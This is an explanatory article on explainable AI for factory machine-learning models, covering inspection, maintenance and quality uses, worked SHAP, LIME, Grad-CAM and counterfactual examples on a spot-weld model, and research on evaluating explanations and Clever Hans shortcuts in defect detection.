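# Explainable AI in manufacturing: why machine-learning decisions on the factory floor need domain context

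## What do machine-learning models decide in a factory, and who acts on the result?

Explainable AI (XAI) in manufacturing is a field of research and engineering that aims to show factory staff why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rules from past examples instead of getting them from a programmer. For instance, it can learn to tell sound castings from cracked ones using a few thousand labelled photographs. Factories use these models to find defects, predict machine failures, estimate product quality from sensor readings and plan production. The operators, technicians and engineers who deal with the results often cannot see what those results are based on. *Towards next-gen smart manufacturing systems* (Abhilash, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing explanation methods have not solved this problem, partly because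 it is difficult to offer contextual understanding.

In 2025, 17.3% of EU manufacturers with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology, up from 10.6% a year earlier. Polozova and Salikhov (2026) calculated these shares in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in EU Industry*, using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The shares count any use of AI, including text tools in the office. Only 2.8% of EU manufacturers used AI in production itself in 2024, according to the OECD's *AI in manufacturing* (2026).

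### Four uses and their errors

Visual inspection is one of the most established uses. A camera photographs each part on the line, and the model classifies it as acceptable or defective, sometimes also giving the type of defect and its location. For welds, the types include incomplete penetration, burn-through and misalignment. Moba Group, which builds egg-processing machines, uses video analysis to find cracked eggs, which people used to detect by methods such as tapping the shells. An inspector then rechecks, repairs or scraps the flagged item, or a mechanical arm ejects it without human review. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary recheck or the loss of a good part, while a missed defect reaches the next station or the customer, where it usually costs far more.

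Because defects are rare, false alarms can outnumber real finds even when a model is very accurate. The OECD cites a study of weld inspection that reported accuracy above 99%. If a hypothetical line makes 100,000 parts and 100 are defective, a model that catches 99% of the defects and wrongly flags 1% of the good parts will flag 99 defective parts and 999 good ones. An inspector will find a real defect in about one of every eleven flagged parts.

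Predictive maintenance schedules service by a machine's estimated condition instead of a fixed calendar. The model uses vibration, temperature, pressure and sound readings from sensors on the machine, along with records of past repairs and failures. Its output may be an alert that the machine has left its normal pattern, a diagnosis (such as a bearing defect rather than a misaligned shaft), or an estimate of how long a component will last. A maintenance planner or technician decides whether to stop the machine. If they stop it for a false alert, the plant loses production time and may throw away a sound component. If the model misses a fault, the machine breaks down unexpectedly. Reliable machines seldom fail, so the models have few failures to learn from. A model built on data from one machine, line or factory also often performs poorly on another, according to *2026 Roadmap on Artificial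 Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026).

Some qualities of a part don't show up on camera, and measuring them may destroy the part. A model can instead estimate them from process readings such as temperature, pressure or speed. The automation company Comau records high-speed thermal footage of laser welds during battery assembly, and its models assess each weld's mechanical and electrical resistance from how it cools. An operator or process engineer receives the estimate as a number, or a warning that the settings are drifting, and can adjust them. On a continuous line, they might change the roller speed or cooling time once the surface starts to roughen. An estimate that is too optimistic lets a bad batch continue, while one that is too pessimistic leads someone to scrap good product or adjust a process that was running well, which can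 cause defects.

Planning models take in orders, stock levels, delivery times and the state of the machines, and return a demand forecast, a schedule or an assignment of jobs. A production planner or shift supervisor acts on them. Forecasting too much demand leaves unsold stock, while forecasting too little leaves customers waiting. A schedule can also fail because workers cannot keep up with it, which harms them as well as production. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) criticises conventional scheduling models for treating workers as standard resources with a fixed speed, so that everyone gets the same workload however tired they are.

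Where the decision is yes or no, a simple rule connects the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability that a part is defective, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging the part pays when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a needless recheck costs €10 and an escaped defect costs €990, the inspector should recheck any part with more than a 1% chance of being bad. If the two costs are equal, the threshold rises to 50%. Two plants may therefore need to take opposite actions on the same prediction, and the sensor data include neither cost.

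### Black boxes, interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Many factory models are black boxes, meaning that people can see the output but cannot tell from the model's workings why it was produced. A deep neural network, the usual choice for images, combines a very large number of learned values, few of which mean anything to an engineer on their own. A model may also be opaque because its vendor refuses to disclose how it works, as Sofianidis, Rožanec and colleagues (2021) note in *A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing*. This matters in manufacturing because most firms get their AI from outside; according to the OECD, fewer than 2% of EU manufacturers developed any in-house in 2024. Opacity also depends on the observer, since a model that baffles an analyst may be clear enough to the machine-learning engineer.

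An interpretable model is one that a person can follow directly. The standard example is a short decision tree, a chain of if-then questions that ends in a prediction. Abhilash and colleagues point out that models become less interpretable as they grow. A system with hundreds of rules may be readable line by line but too large for anyone to keep in mind.

The alternative for a black box is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes for the finished model without changing it. SHAP, a widely used method, gives each input a number for its contribution to a prediction, while a heatmap marks the parts of an image that most affected the output. Because the explanation is computed separately, it can misdescribe the model. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model computes. Even a faithful explanation may be hard to use. Abhilash and colleagues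 observe that post-hoc explanations often require some knowledge of the method that produced them, which puts non-experts at a disadvantage.

### Felt trust and appropriate reliance

The usual argument for explaining factory models is that people will not trust them otherwise. Abhilash and colleagues write that mistrust of inexplicable systems has hindered or delayed the adoption of AI in several areas of manufacturing, and Lee and colleagues say that engineers find it difficult to fully trust black-box outputs when the stakes are high. This is plausible, but the figures the OECD reports from the official EU survey neither support nor contradict it, because none of the listed reasons for not using AI concerns opaque models. Manufacturers' most common reason in 2024 was lack of expertise, cited by more than 7.5% of enterprises, followed by data problems, worries about legal consequences and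 incompatible equipment.

The word "trust" is also ambiguous. It can mean the confidence a person feels in a model, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, or what the person does with the model's output. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To measure it, a researcher has to know the correct answers and compare people's decisions with them.

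Two inspectors can trust a model to very different degrees and still make equally good decisions. In an invented example, a model classifies 100 parts as good or bad and gets 90 right. One inspector trusts it completely and accepts every verdict, so she also gets 90 right. Her more sceptical colleague overrules 20 verdicts, including all ten of the model's mistakes but also ten that were correct, so he gets 90 right too. A persuasive explanation might raise his trust in the model without changing his score. To do better than 90, an inspector has to tell the model's correct verdicts from its mistakes, and an explanation is useful for improving the score only if it helps with that.

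Pereira and colleagues similarly say that when a system adapts schedules and tasks to workers, the workers must be able to calibrate their trust in it over time. This means matching their confidence to how well the system performs, which for a poor model means trusting it less.

### A narrow weld

Suppose a car-body plant joins steel sheets by resistance spot welding (the example and its numbers are invented). Two copper electrodes squeeze the sheets together and pass a strong current through them, and the metal between the tips melts and then sets as a small round weld. Narrow welds tend to be weak, but the most direct way to check a weld's width is to tear the joint apart. So the plant uses a model that estimates the width from electrode wear and welding current. The model's average prediction is 5.0 mm, but it predicts 4.0 mm for the weld the robot has just made.

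A technician at the line sees this number and has to decide what to do, even if the decision is to let the line run. A post-hoc explanation could add how much each of the two inputs contributed to the missing millimetre. But it would leave out most of what the technician needs to act on the prediction, which is domain context, meaning knowledge of the process, the equipment, recent events and the available actions.

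Knowledge of the process covers how welding works. More current generally makes a wider weld, until molten metal spatters out, and worn tips make the weld narrower because they spread the current over a larger area. Knowledge of the equipment covers this particular welding gun and the source of its wear reading, which in this plant is only a count of welds since the tips were last changed. Recent events can also change the conclusion. If a colleague fitted new tips an hour ago and forgot to reset the counter, the model's wear input is wrong, and the weld may be good.

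The technician can grind the tips back into shape or pull the part for testing, but only the process engineer is allowed to change the current. Sofianidis and colleagues say that explanations meant to support a decision or an action should give information about features the user can act on. By that standard, an explanation that points to the current is more useful to the engineer than to the technician, although the prediction and the calculation behind it are the same for both.

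### What "domain context is needed" can mean

The statement that explanations in a factory need domain context can mean that the person, the explanation or the model needs that context, and these are separate claims.

The reader claim is that whoever reads the explanation must have domain knowledge. An experienced welder who sees "electrode wear" at the top of a list will think of the tips, the counter and the last shift's repairs, but a new employee won't make those connections. On this view, the remedy is to train readers or send the explanation to the right person. This problem is different from the one Abhilash and colleagues raise about post-hoc methods, because a welder may know electrodes well without understanding how SHAP calculates its numbers.

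The content claim is that the explanation itself must contain domain context. The technician's screen would then show the predicted width and each input's contribution, along with the time of the last tip change and the steps the technician may take. Adding this context doesn't require changing the model, but somebody has to record the facts in a searchable form, such as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. Some procedure then has to select the facts relevant to this weld.

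According to the model claim, engineers have to put the knowledge into the model when they build it. They might choose inputs that matter physically, or constrain the model so that, within the normal range, a higher current can never lower the predicted width. Lee and colleagues write that purely data-driven models have difficulty representing the complex physical principles that govern many manufacturing processes, and this difficulty motivates such designs.

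A plant could satisfy any one of these claims without the others. The experienced welder may do well with a bare list of numbers from a model that contains no physics. A model with the physics built in may predict widths accurately without explaining them. The claims also need different evidence. If experienced welders made better decisions than novices when given the same explanation, that would support the reader claim, but it would not show whether a plant should add maintenance records to the screen. To test that, researchers would have to give similar people the same predictions, with and without the records, and count the correct decisions. Testing the model claim requires no explanation. Researchers could compare predictions from two models, one with the knowledge built in and one without, against measured weld widths.

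## What do the standard explanation methods tell a user?

The technician at the welding line has a prediction of 4.0 mm, a millimetre below the model's average. The most common ways for software to explain such a prediction are SHAP, LIME, image heatmaps (for models that work on photographs) and counterfactual explanations. Each gives different information about the model, and none requires anyone to supply knowledge of welding.

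### SHAP

SHAP shows how much each input moved a prediction away from the average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the average prediction and the one being explained.

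The calculation starts from the average prediction and adds the inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change that follows when it joins. Since that change can depend on which inputs joined earlier, SHAP averages it over every possible order. For input *i* out of *n* inputs, the formula is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when only the inputs in *S* have known values, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

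The weld model has only two inputs, so four predictions are enough:

| Known inputs | Average predicted width |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5.0 mm |
| Electrode wear only | 4.4 mm |
| Current only | 4.8 mm |
| Both | 4.0 mm |

The model cannot run with an input missing. To get the 4.4 mm, the software keeps this weld's wear reading, fills in the currents of many past welds, and averages the predictions. With two inputs there are two possible orders, so each fraction is ½:

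φ(wear) = ½(4.4 − 5.0) + ½(4.0 − 4.8) = −0.7 mm

φ(current) = ½(4.8 − 5.0) + ½(4.0 − 4.4) = −0.3 mm

The two values add up to −1.0 mm, which is exactly the missing width. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values satisfy both this property and two other conditions. An absent input must get no credit, and an input's credit must not fall when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before.

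The final numbers don't show how much of the effect comes from wear and current acting together, which an engineer might want to know. The wear reading alone lowers the prediction by 0.6 mm, and the current alone lowers it by 0.2 mm. A further 0.2 mm reduction appears only when worn tips and a low current occur together, and SHAP splits it evenly between the two readings.

The number of groups doubles with every added input. A chemical process with 53 measured variables has about nine quadrillion groups, so the software has to estimate the values. To simplify the estimate, it often treats the inputs as independent of one another, which they seldom are in a factory.

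### LIME

LIME is concerned with how the prediction responds to changes close to the case at hand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that works for any model. The software creates many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each of them, and gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the black box's answers. If *f* is the black box, *g* the simple model and π(*z*) the weight of copy *z*, the software looks for the *g* that minimises

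Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

with a limit on how many inputs *g* may use. For text, the altered copies lack some of the words. For images, they have some patches greyed out.

For the narrow weld, LIME might report that every 100 extra welds on the tips reduce the predicted width by 0.05 mm, and every extra 0.1 kA of current increases it by 0.1 mm (these numbers are also invented). These slopes look more useful for adjusting a machine than SHAP's −0.7 and −0.3, but they hold only for similar welds, and the report may not show how similar a weld must be. *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Cohen, Huan and Ni, 2023) warns that this neighbourhood is hard to define and that LIME's random sampling makes the results unstable. A technician who runs LIME twice on the same weld may therefore get two different answers.

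LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights can produce contributions that don't add up to the prediction, but that with one particular choice of weights, the same fitting procedure estimates Shapley values. They called this version Kernel SHAP.

### Image heatmaps

A list of contributions for a million pixels would be unreadable, so inspection systems tend to show a heatmap of where in the image the evidence for a class lies. One widely used technique is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. In the last of these layers, each detector produces a coarse grid of values that are high where its pattern occurs.

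Suppose the network has classified a casting as cracked. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the "cracked" score would respond to a small increase in each cell of each grid, and averages the results to get one weight per detector. It then multiplies every grid by its weight and adds them together. If *Aᵏ* is the grid of detector *k* and α*ₖ* its weight, the map is

*L* = ReLU( Σ α*ₖ* *Aᵏ* ),

where ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, so that only regions that count in favour of "cracked" remain. Finally, the software stretches the map to the size of the photograph and colours it.

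In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is only 14 by 14 cells. On a photograph 1,400 pixels wide, one cell would cover a square 100 pixels across, much wider than a hairline crack. An older technique, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Its maps look similar, but the network has to run again for every patch, so it is far slower.

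A heatmap shows where the network detected something, but not what it detected. A bright spot on a weld seam could come from a crack, a scratch or a reflection. Ahangar, Farhat and Sivanathan (2026), in *Explainable AI-driven quality and condition monitoring in smart manufacturing*, applied Grad-CAM, occlusion, SHAP and two other techniques to models for casting defects, metal-surface defects and unusual machine sounds. They concluded that the explanations let people match the models' behaviour to physically meaningful defects and faults. However, people can only do this if they know what the defect looks like. Only experiments with inspectors can show whether heatmaps make them more accurate.

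### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) set out the standard form: the output was *p* because certain inputs had certain values, and if those inputs had had other values while everything else stayed constant, the output would have been *p′*. To find such a case, the software searches for an altered input *x′* close to the real input *x*, using

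min over *x′*, max over λ:  λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

Here *y′* is the output the user wants, and *d* is the distance between the real case and the altered one. The software raises λ until the altered case's output is close enough to *y′*. To calculate *d*, it divides the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data, then adds up the results, so a change counts as small if the input often varies that much. This distance also favours solutions that alter only a few inputs.

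If the plant wants a width of at least 4.5 mm, one counterfactual for the weld is a current 0.5 kA higher, and another is a wear reading 1,000 welds lower. Both correctly describe the model. But the wear reading is only a weld count, so a technician could satisfy the second counterfactual by resetting the counter, which would raise the prediction to 4.5 mm without widening the weld.

An industrial case has a similar limit. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents a method that explained an alarm about an unbalanced rotor by changing two vibration signals, where other approaches changed every signal. On the industrial test data, 1,338 of its 1,350 counterfactuals for true alarms were valid. An explanation with fewer changes is easier to read, but strong vibration is a symptom of the imbalance. A mechanic reduces it by balancing the rotor,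 and the rotor's balance is not among the model's inputs.

The phrase "everything else stayed constant" is also a problem. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that counterfactual methods ignore how changing one input may change another in the real world. In spot welding, a higher current also heats the tips and wears them faster, so an engineer who follows the first counterfactual will gradually change the other input too.

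### The choice of comparison

SHAP's −0.7 and −0.3 are exact, but only relative to a baseline, which here is the average over all past welds. Common baselines include the average input, a sample of the training data and an input of all zeros. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind depends on such choices, and that an attribution means little unless its user knows what they were.

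Suppose the engineer compares the narrow weld only with past welds whose tips were equally worn. The average prediction for this group, with the currents filled in as before, is 4.4 mm. Every weld in the group has the same wear reading, so wear contributes 0 and current contributes −0.4 mm. Current now accounts for the whole shortfall, whereas tip wear accounted for most of it with the first baseline. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why this weld is narrower than welds in general, and the second explains why it is narrower than others from similarly worn tips. The bars alone don't show the technician which comparison the software made.

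Explanation methods also differ in how they handle linked inputs. Many welding controllers raise the current as the electrodes wear, so worn tips and high currents usually occur together. In the example above, the software filled in the missing currents from all past welds, including some with new tips. This is the marginal (or interventional) approach. The conditional approach fills in only values that tend to occur with the known input.

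For the narrow weld, the conditional approach might give 4.6 mm with wear alone, because past welds with tips this worn usually had a higher current to compensate. With current alone it might give 5.2 mm, since such a low current is normally a sign of fresh tips. The contributions then become

φ(wear) = ½(4.6 − 5.0) + ½(4.0 − 5.2) = −0.8 mm

φ(current) = ½(5.2 − 5.0) + ½(4.0 − 4.6) = −0.2 mm.

This calculation uses the same model, weld and 5.0 mm baseline as the first, but attributes a third of the current's earlier share to wear. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent.

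*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious faults in both the marginal and conditional approaches. The marginal approach runs the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as new tips with the current meant for worn ones, so the model has had no examples of them to learn from. The conditional approach can give credit to an input that the model doesn't use, merely because it is correlated with one that it does. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. In its experiments, marginal values were better for finding changes that would alter a model's prediction, while conditional values recovered more of the true relationships in a biological dataset. An engineer debugging the weld model would therefore want marginal values, while one studying the welding process might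 prefer conditional values.

### Attribution and physical cause

Even with a sensible baseline and careful treatment of linked inputs, an attribution describes the model, not necessarily what happened to the metal. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how much the two can differ, using a model that estimates whether a patient has diabetes from blood glucose and the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast. In the paper's simplified formula, glucose starts at 85, rises by 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate and by 40 if the patient has diabetes, and varies a little at random.

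If a patient with a reading of 129 ate 110 grams of carbohydrates at breakfast, the meal accounts for all 44 points above 85, and she is probably healthy. If she ate 10 grams, it accounts for only 4 points, and diabetes could explain the other 40. A good model therefore lowers the probability of diabetes when breakfast was large, and the Shapley value for carbohydrates is negative. Interpreting that value as a causal effect would imply that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

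The same pattern can easily arise in a factory. A model might use a bearing's temperature and the temperature of the hall to predict whether the bearing is failing. On a hot day, the warm hall accounts for part of the bearing's heat, so a high hall temperature lowers the predicted risk. A maintenance planner who took the negative bar for hall temperature at face value might wrongly conclude that warm air is good for bearings.

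Martin and Haufe's remedy is to calculate what would happen if somebody set the other inputs to given values, instead of just observing them. In their example, this reduces carbohydrates' contribution to zero. But the calculation needs a diagram of what causes what, and they point out that data alone generally cannot supply one. A person who knows the process has to draw or at least check it. The diagram makes domain context part of the explanation itself, regardless of what the reader knows.

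Attributions can also change when nothing about the machine has changed. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate how long simulated aircraft engines would last. They then retrained the same kind of network from a different random starting point and compared the explanations for 40 engines. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking of the inputs, agreement was 0.63 for one attribution method (Integrated Gradients) and 0.56 for occlusion. Adding a little noise to the sensor readings barely changed the rankings (agreement was about 0.98). The explanations therefore depended partly on chance in training, though their stability under noise could reasonably lead a maintenance engineer to think they showed the engine's condition.

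Users also can't tell from these numbers alone what action to take. A contribution of −0.3 mm from the current doesn't show whether anyone should raise the current, though operators may still read a large bar as an instruction. Counterfactuals and LIME's slopes are closer to guidance because they describe changes, but neither method accounts for which changes are possible unless someone builds in the limits. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) says that turning a SHAP plot into a decision to replace a cutting tool takes expertise that a typical machining shop may not have.

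### Tests against a known answer

Explanations are hard to check in a real plant because nobody knows the true effect of every input. Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling* by simulating an electric arc furnace, which makes steel by melting metal with a powerful electric arc. The models had to predict the share of carbon in the finished steel from inputs that included the arc's power, the flow of oxygen and the rate at which carbon was added. About a week of simulation produced roughly 10,000 examples.

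The furnace was simulated, so the researchers could calculate exactly how much a small change in each input would change the carbon content. They used these true sensitivities as the reference for judging five explanation methods. Three measure effects, meaning how the output responds to a change in an input: the model's plain gradient, a gradient averaged over similar cases, and a local version of accumulated local effects (ALE), which adds up such responses. The other two were LIME and SHAP. The researchers rescaled every explanation to run from 0 to 1 and scored it by its squared distance from the reference, with 1 as a perfect score. In tests with random data, a worthless explanation scored around 0.55.

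The averaged gradient and ALE came close to the true sensitivities when they explained an accurate model built from many decision trees, and they remained fairly accurate as noise was added to the training data. LIME and SHAP did not recover the sensitivities, even on a simple two-input test formula without noise. The effect-based methods scored lower, however, when the underlying model predicted badly.

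This result is damaging for anyone who uses SHAP values to decide which settings to change, but it doesn't show that SHAP was miscalculated. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours methods that measure effects. SHAP measures something else, as Lundberg and Lee's formula shows for a model that is a weighted sum of independent inputs. In that case, an input's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from its average. If the arc's power is average, its SHAP value is correctly zero, even if the carbon content would respond strongly to more power, which may be what the furnace operator wants to know.

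The ranking changes when accuracy is measured differently. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) used real tabular data to test how well a black-box model's predictions can be reconstructed from its explanations. SHAP ranked first, ahead of ALE, and LIME ranked last. This test compared the explanations with the model, whereas Kantz and colleagues compared them with the process. A buyer who reads that SHAP is "the most accurate" method should therefore check which comparison was used.

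SHAP has done even worse at finding the source of a fault, which is closer to what a plant needs. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) used data from a small but realistic water-treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators. Researchers had staged attacks on the plant, so the affected devices were known. Each method ranked the sensors by their contribution to an alarm. On average, Kernel SHAP's top three contained 5.5% of the sensors responsible, while picking three of the 51 at random would find 5.9%.

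A Shapley method adapted to time series reached 39.3%, and the researchers' own method reached 53.7%. Their method compares the alarm with past normal periods that most resemble it in all the other sensors, so it accounts for the links between sensors. It still missed almost half of the responsible sensors. Although the researchers were evaluating their own method, the gap suggests that treating sensors as independent makes explanations considerably less accurate when the sensors move together. The result also complicates the case for recorded domain knowledge, because the improvement came from using the sensor data better, without an ontology or maintenance log.

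Control systems make it harder to find a fault's cause. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) compares SHAP with Integrated Gradients on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant often used as a benchmark. For most faults, the two methods identified the same variables. When the reactor's cooling-water temperature varied, both identified the reactor's temperature and its cooling, which is where an engineer would look.

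SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave different explanations for a fault in which the composition of a feed stream varied. SHAP ranked the compressor's work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water highest, while Integrated Gradients ranked the temperature and flow of the reactor's cooling water highest. Neither pair includes a measurement of composition, although the model identified the fault with 99% accuracy. The plant's controllers had reacted to the disturbance and spread its effects to other equipment, and a model can recognise a fault from those effects. Gravanis and colleagues judged SHAP's explanation the more informative, but they needed their own knowledge of the plant to do so. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (Krohling, 2025) uses SHAP on the same benchmark, but only as a first step to narrow down the variables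 before algorithms draw diagrams of how a fault spreads.

### Attributions as an engineer's tool

Defenders of these methods can reply that much of this criticism faults a debugging tool for not telling users what to do. An engineer checking a model wants to know what it computes, including its mistakes. An explanation that replaced the odd patterns the model relies on with sound physical reasons would hide that information.

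Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that sorted messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right 94% of the time on test data. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the messages' headers and had nothing to do with religion, a flaw that the accuracy figure did not reveal. People without expertise in machine learning then improved such a model by removing the irrelevant words that LIME had exposed. In a factory, the equivalent might be a model that predicts defects from a batch number.

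Explanation methods have also succeeded in industry. Cohen and colleagues report that Senoner and colleagues used SHAP in semiconductor manufacturing at Hitachi Energy in Zurich to find what was driving quality, then recommended improvements that significantly reduced the loss of good product. Cohen and colleagues themselves grouped predictions about failing turbofan engines by their Shapley values. Rules of one or two conditions described 12 of the 16 groups, each with a precision above 85%, so more than 85% of the cases matching a rule belonged to the right group. Analysts in both projects had time to study patterns across many cases, unlike someone deciding about one weld while the line runs.

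Even critics of these methods mostly accept their use by developers. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* doubts the value of simple local models outside debugging by expert programmers, and the tool-wear paper describes SHAP and LIME output as designed for developers and data scientists. The dispute is over whether the same output should be shown to other people.

In *Local Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Process Monitoring in Manufacturing*, Mehdiyev and Fettke (2020) designed Shapley explanations for process planners at a company that makes tools and fixtures. The planners knew production well but knew little about machine learning. They were meant to compare each explanation with their own expertise and decide whether the prediction made sense. The design therefore relies on the planners to supply all the domain context that the Shapley values lack. Mehdiyev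 and Fettke demonstrated the system on partly artificial data.

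## Can an explanation show that a model is right for the wrong reason?

An accurate model can rely on something irrelevant to its task, as the religious-message classifier did with words from the headers. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early-1900s Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts Oskar Pfungst's finding that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was responding to cues in the questioner's posture.

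Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on many of the horse photographs. In manufacturing, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) cites models that predicted the quality of sheet-metal parts mainly from production speed, when they should have used the forces on the metal. Such a model may do well in tests but fail once the plant changes its production speed.

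Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used explanations to look for this problem in defect detection. The work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to an announcement from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD (*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*). The figures that follow come from the 2024 preprint.

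### A detector that compares photographs

The researchers used MVTec AD, a public collection of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, including bottles, pills and wood. The training photographs show only items without defects, because defects are rare and varied. A model learns what normal items look like and gives each new image an anomaly score. The software flags any image whose score exceeds a threshold.

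One of their models, D2Neighbors, scores an image by its distance to the most similar defect-free images. If *x* is the new image and *uⱼ* is stored image *j*, then

score(*x*) = softmin*ⱼ* ‖*x* − *uⱼ*‖², where ‖*x* − *uⱼ*‖² = Σ*ᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *uⱼᵢ*)².

The sum includes the squared difference between the two images for each colour value. The software first shrinks every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so the sum has 150,528 terms. The soft minimum is a smoothed version of the smallest distance. For *N* stored images at distances *dⱼ*, it equals −(1/γ) log[(1/*N*) Σ*ⱼ* exp(−γ*dⱼ*)], so the nearest images count most, especially when γ is large.

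An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A scratch changes 100 of the image's values by 1 each, which adds 100 to the distance. Harmless speckle also makes every value differ from the stored image by 0.03. Each of those differences adds only 0.0009, but together they add about 135. A sound item therefore scores about 135 and a scratched one about 235, so a threshold of 185 separates them, even though most of the scratched item's score comes from speckle.

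### From pixels to frequencies

Kauffmann and colleagues explained the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a model's output to its inputs. For D2Neighbors, it divides the score among the stored images, giving the largest shares to the nearest ones, and then divides each share among the pixels according to their squared differences. The resulting heatmaps largely marked the real defects, although some of the score came from irrelevant background.

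Heatmaps are bad at showing many small contributions. In the invented example, each scratched value contributes about 1,100 times as much as a speckled one, so the scratch would look bright and the rest of the image blank. A viewer could easily miss that the rest contributes more in total.

The researchers therefore also divided the score by frequency. The discrete cosine transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to pixel-sized texture (high frequencies). Applying the transform and then reversing it leaves the image and the score unchanged, but lets the software trace the score to individual waves. If Δ is the difference between the new image and a stored one, and *vₖ* is wave pattern *k*, then

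Σ*ᵢ* Δ*ᵢ*² = Σ*ₖ* (*vₖ* · Δ)².

The left side divides the distance by pixel and the right side divides the same distance by frequency.

Real defects showed up mostly in the middle frequencies. Most of the unexplained background contribution came from high frequencies, where the model responded to bottle edges, lettering on capsules, specks on pills, stripes in wood and individual toothbrush bristles. These features don't normally indicate a defect.

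### A change of resizing software

Kauffmann and colleagues then tested whether this reliance mattered. They had trained the model on photographs shrunk by a crude method that keeps some of the original pixels and discards the rest, which leaves speckle. To simulate a software update after installation, they switched to a method that smooths images as it shrinks them. The new images were better, but the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

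The invented example shows why cleaner images can hide defects. If smoothing reduces the typical difference from 0.03 to 0.02, the speckle adds only 60 to each score. The scratched item now scores 160, below the threshold of 185, and passes as good. A sound item scores 60, so a new threshold would separate the two again, but plant staff would have to know that the update required one.

Two variants of the model support this diagnosis. One added up plain differences instead of squares, which gives small differences more weight, and it lost the most accuracy after the update. The other used fourth powers, which give small differences less weight, and it lost less accuracy than the original.

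The researchers also tested PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector. It uses a pre-trained neural network to describe each patch of an image, measures how far each patch is from its closest match in the sound images, and takes the largest distance as the image's score. Speckle elsewhere in the image should therefore matter less, but PatchCore's accuracy also fell.

To fix this, they blurred every image with an 11-by-11-pixel filter, in training and in use, so that the models could not use the finest detail. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of defects caught with the share of flagged items that are defective (1 is perfect).

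| Product | D2Neighbors, before | After update | After, with blur | PatchCore, before | After update | After, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Capsule | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Pill | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Toothbrush | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Wood | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
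| Average | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

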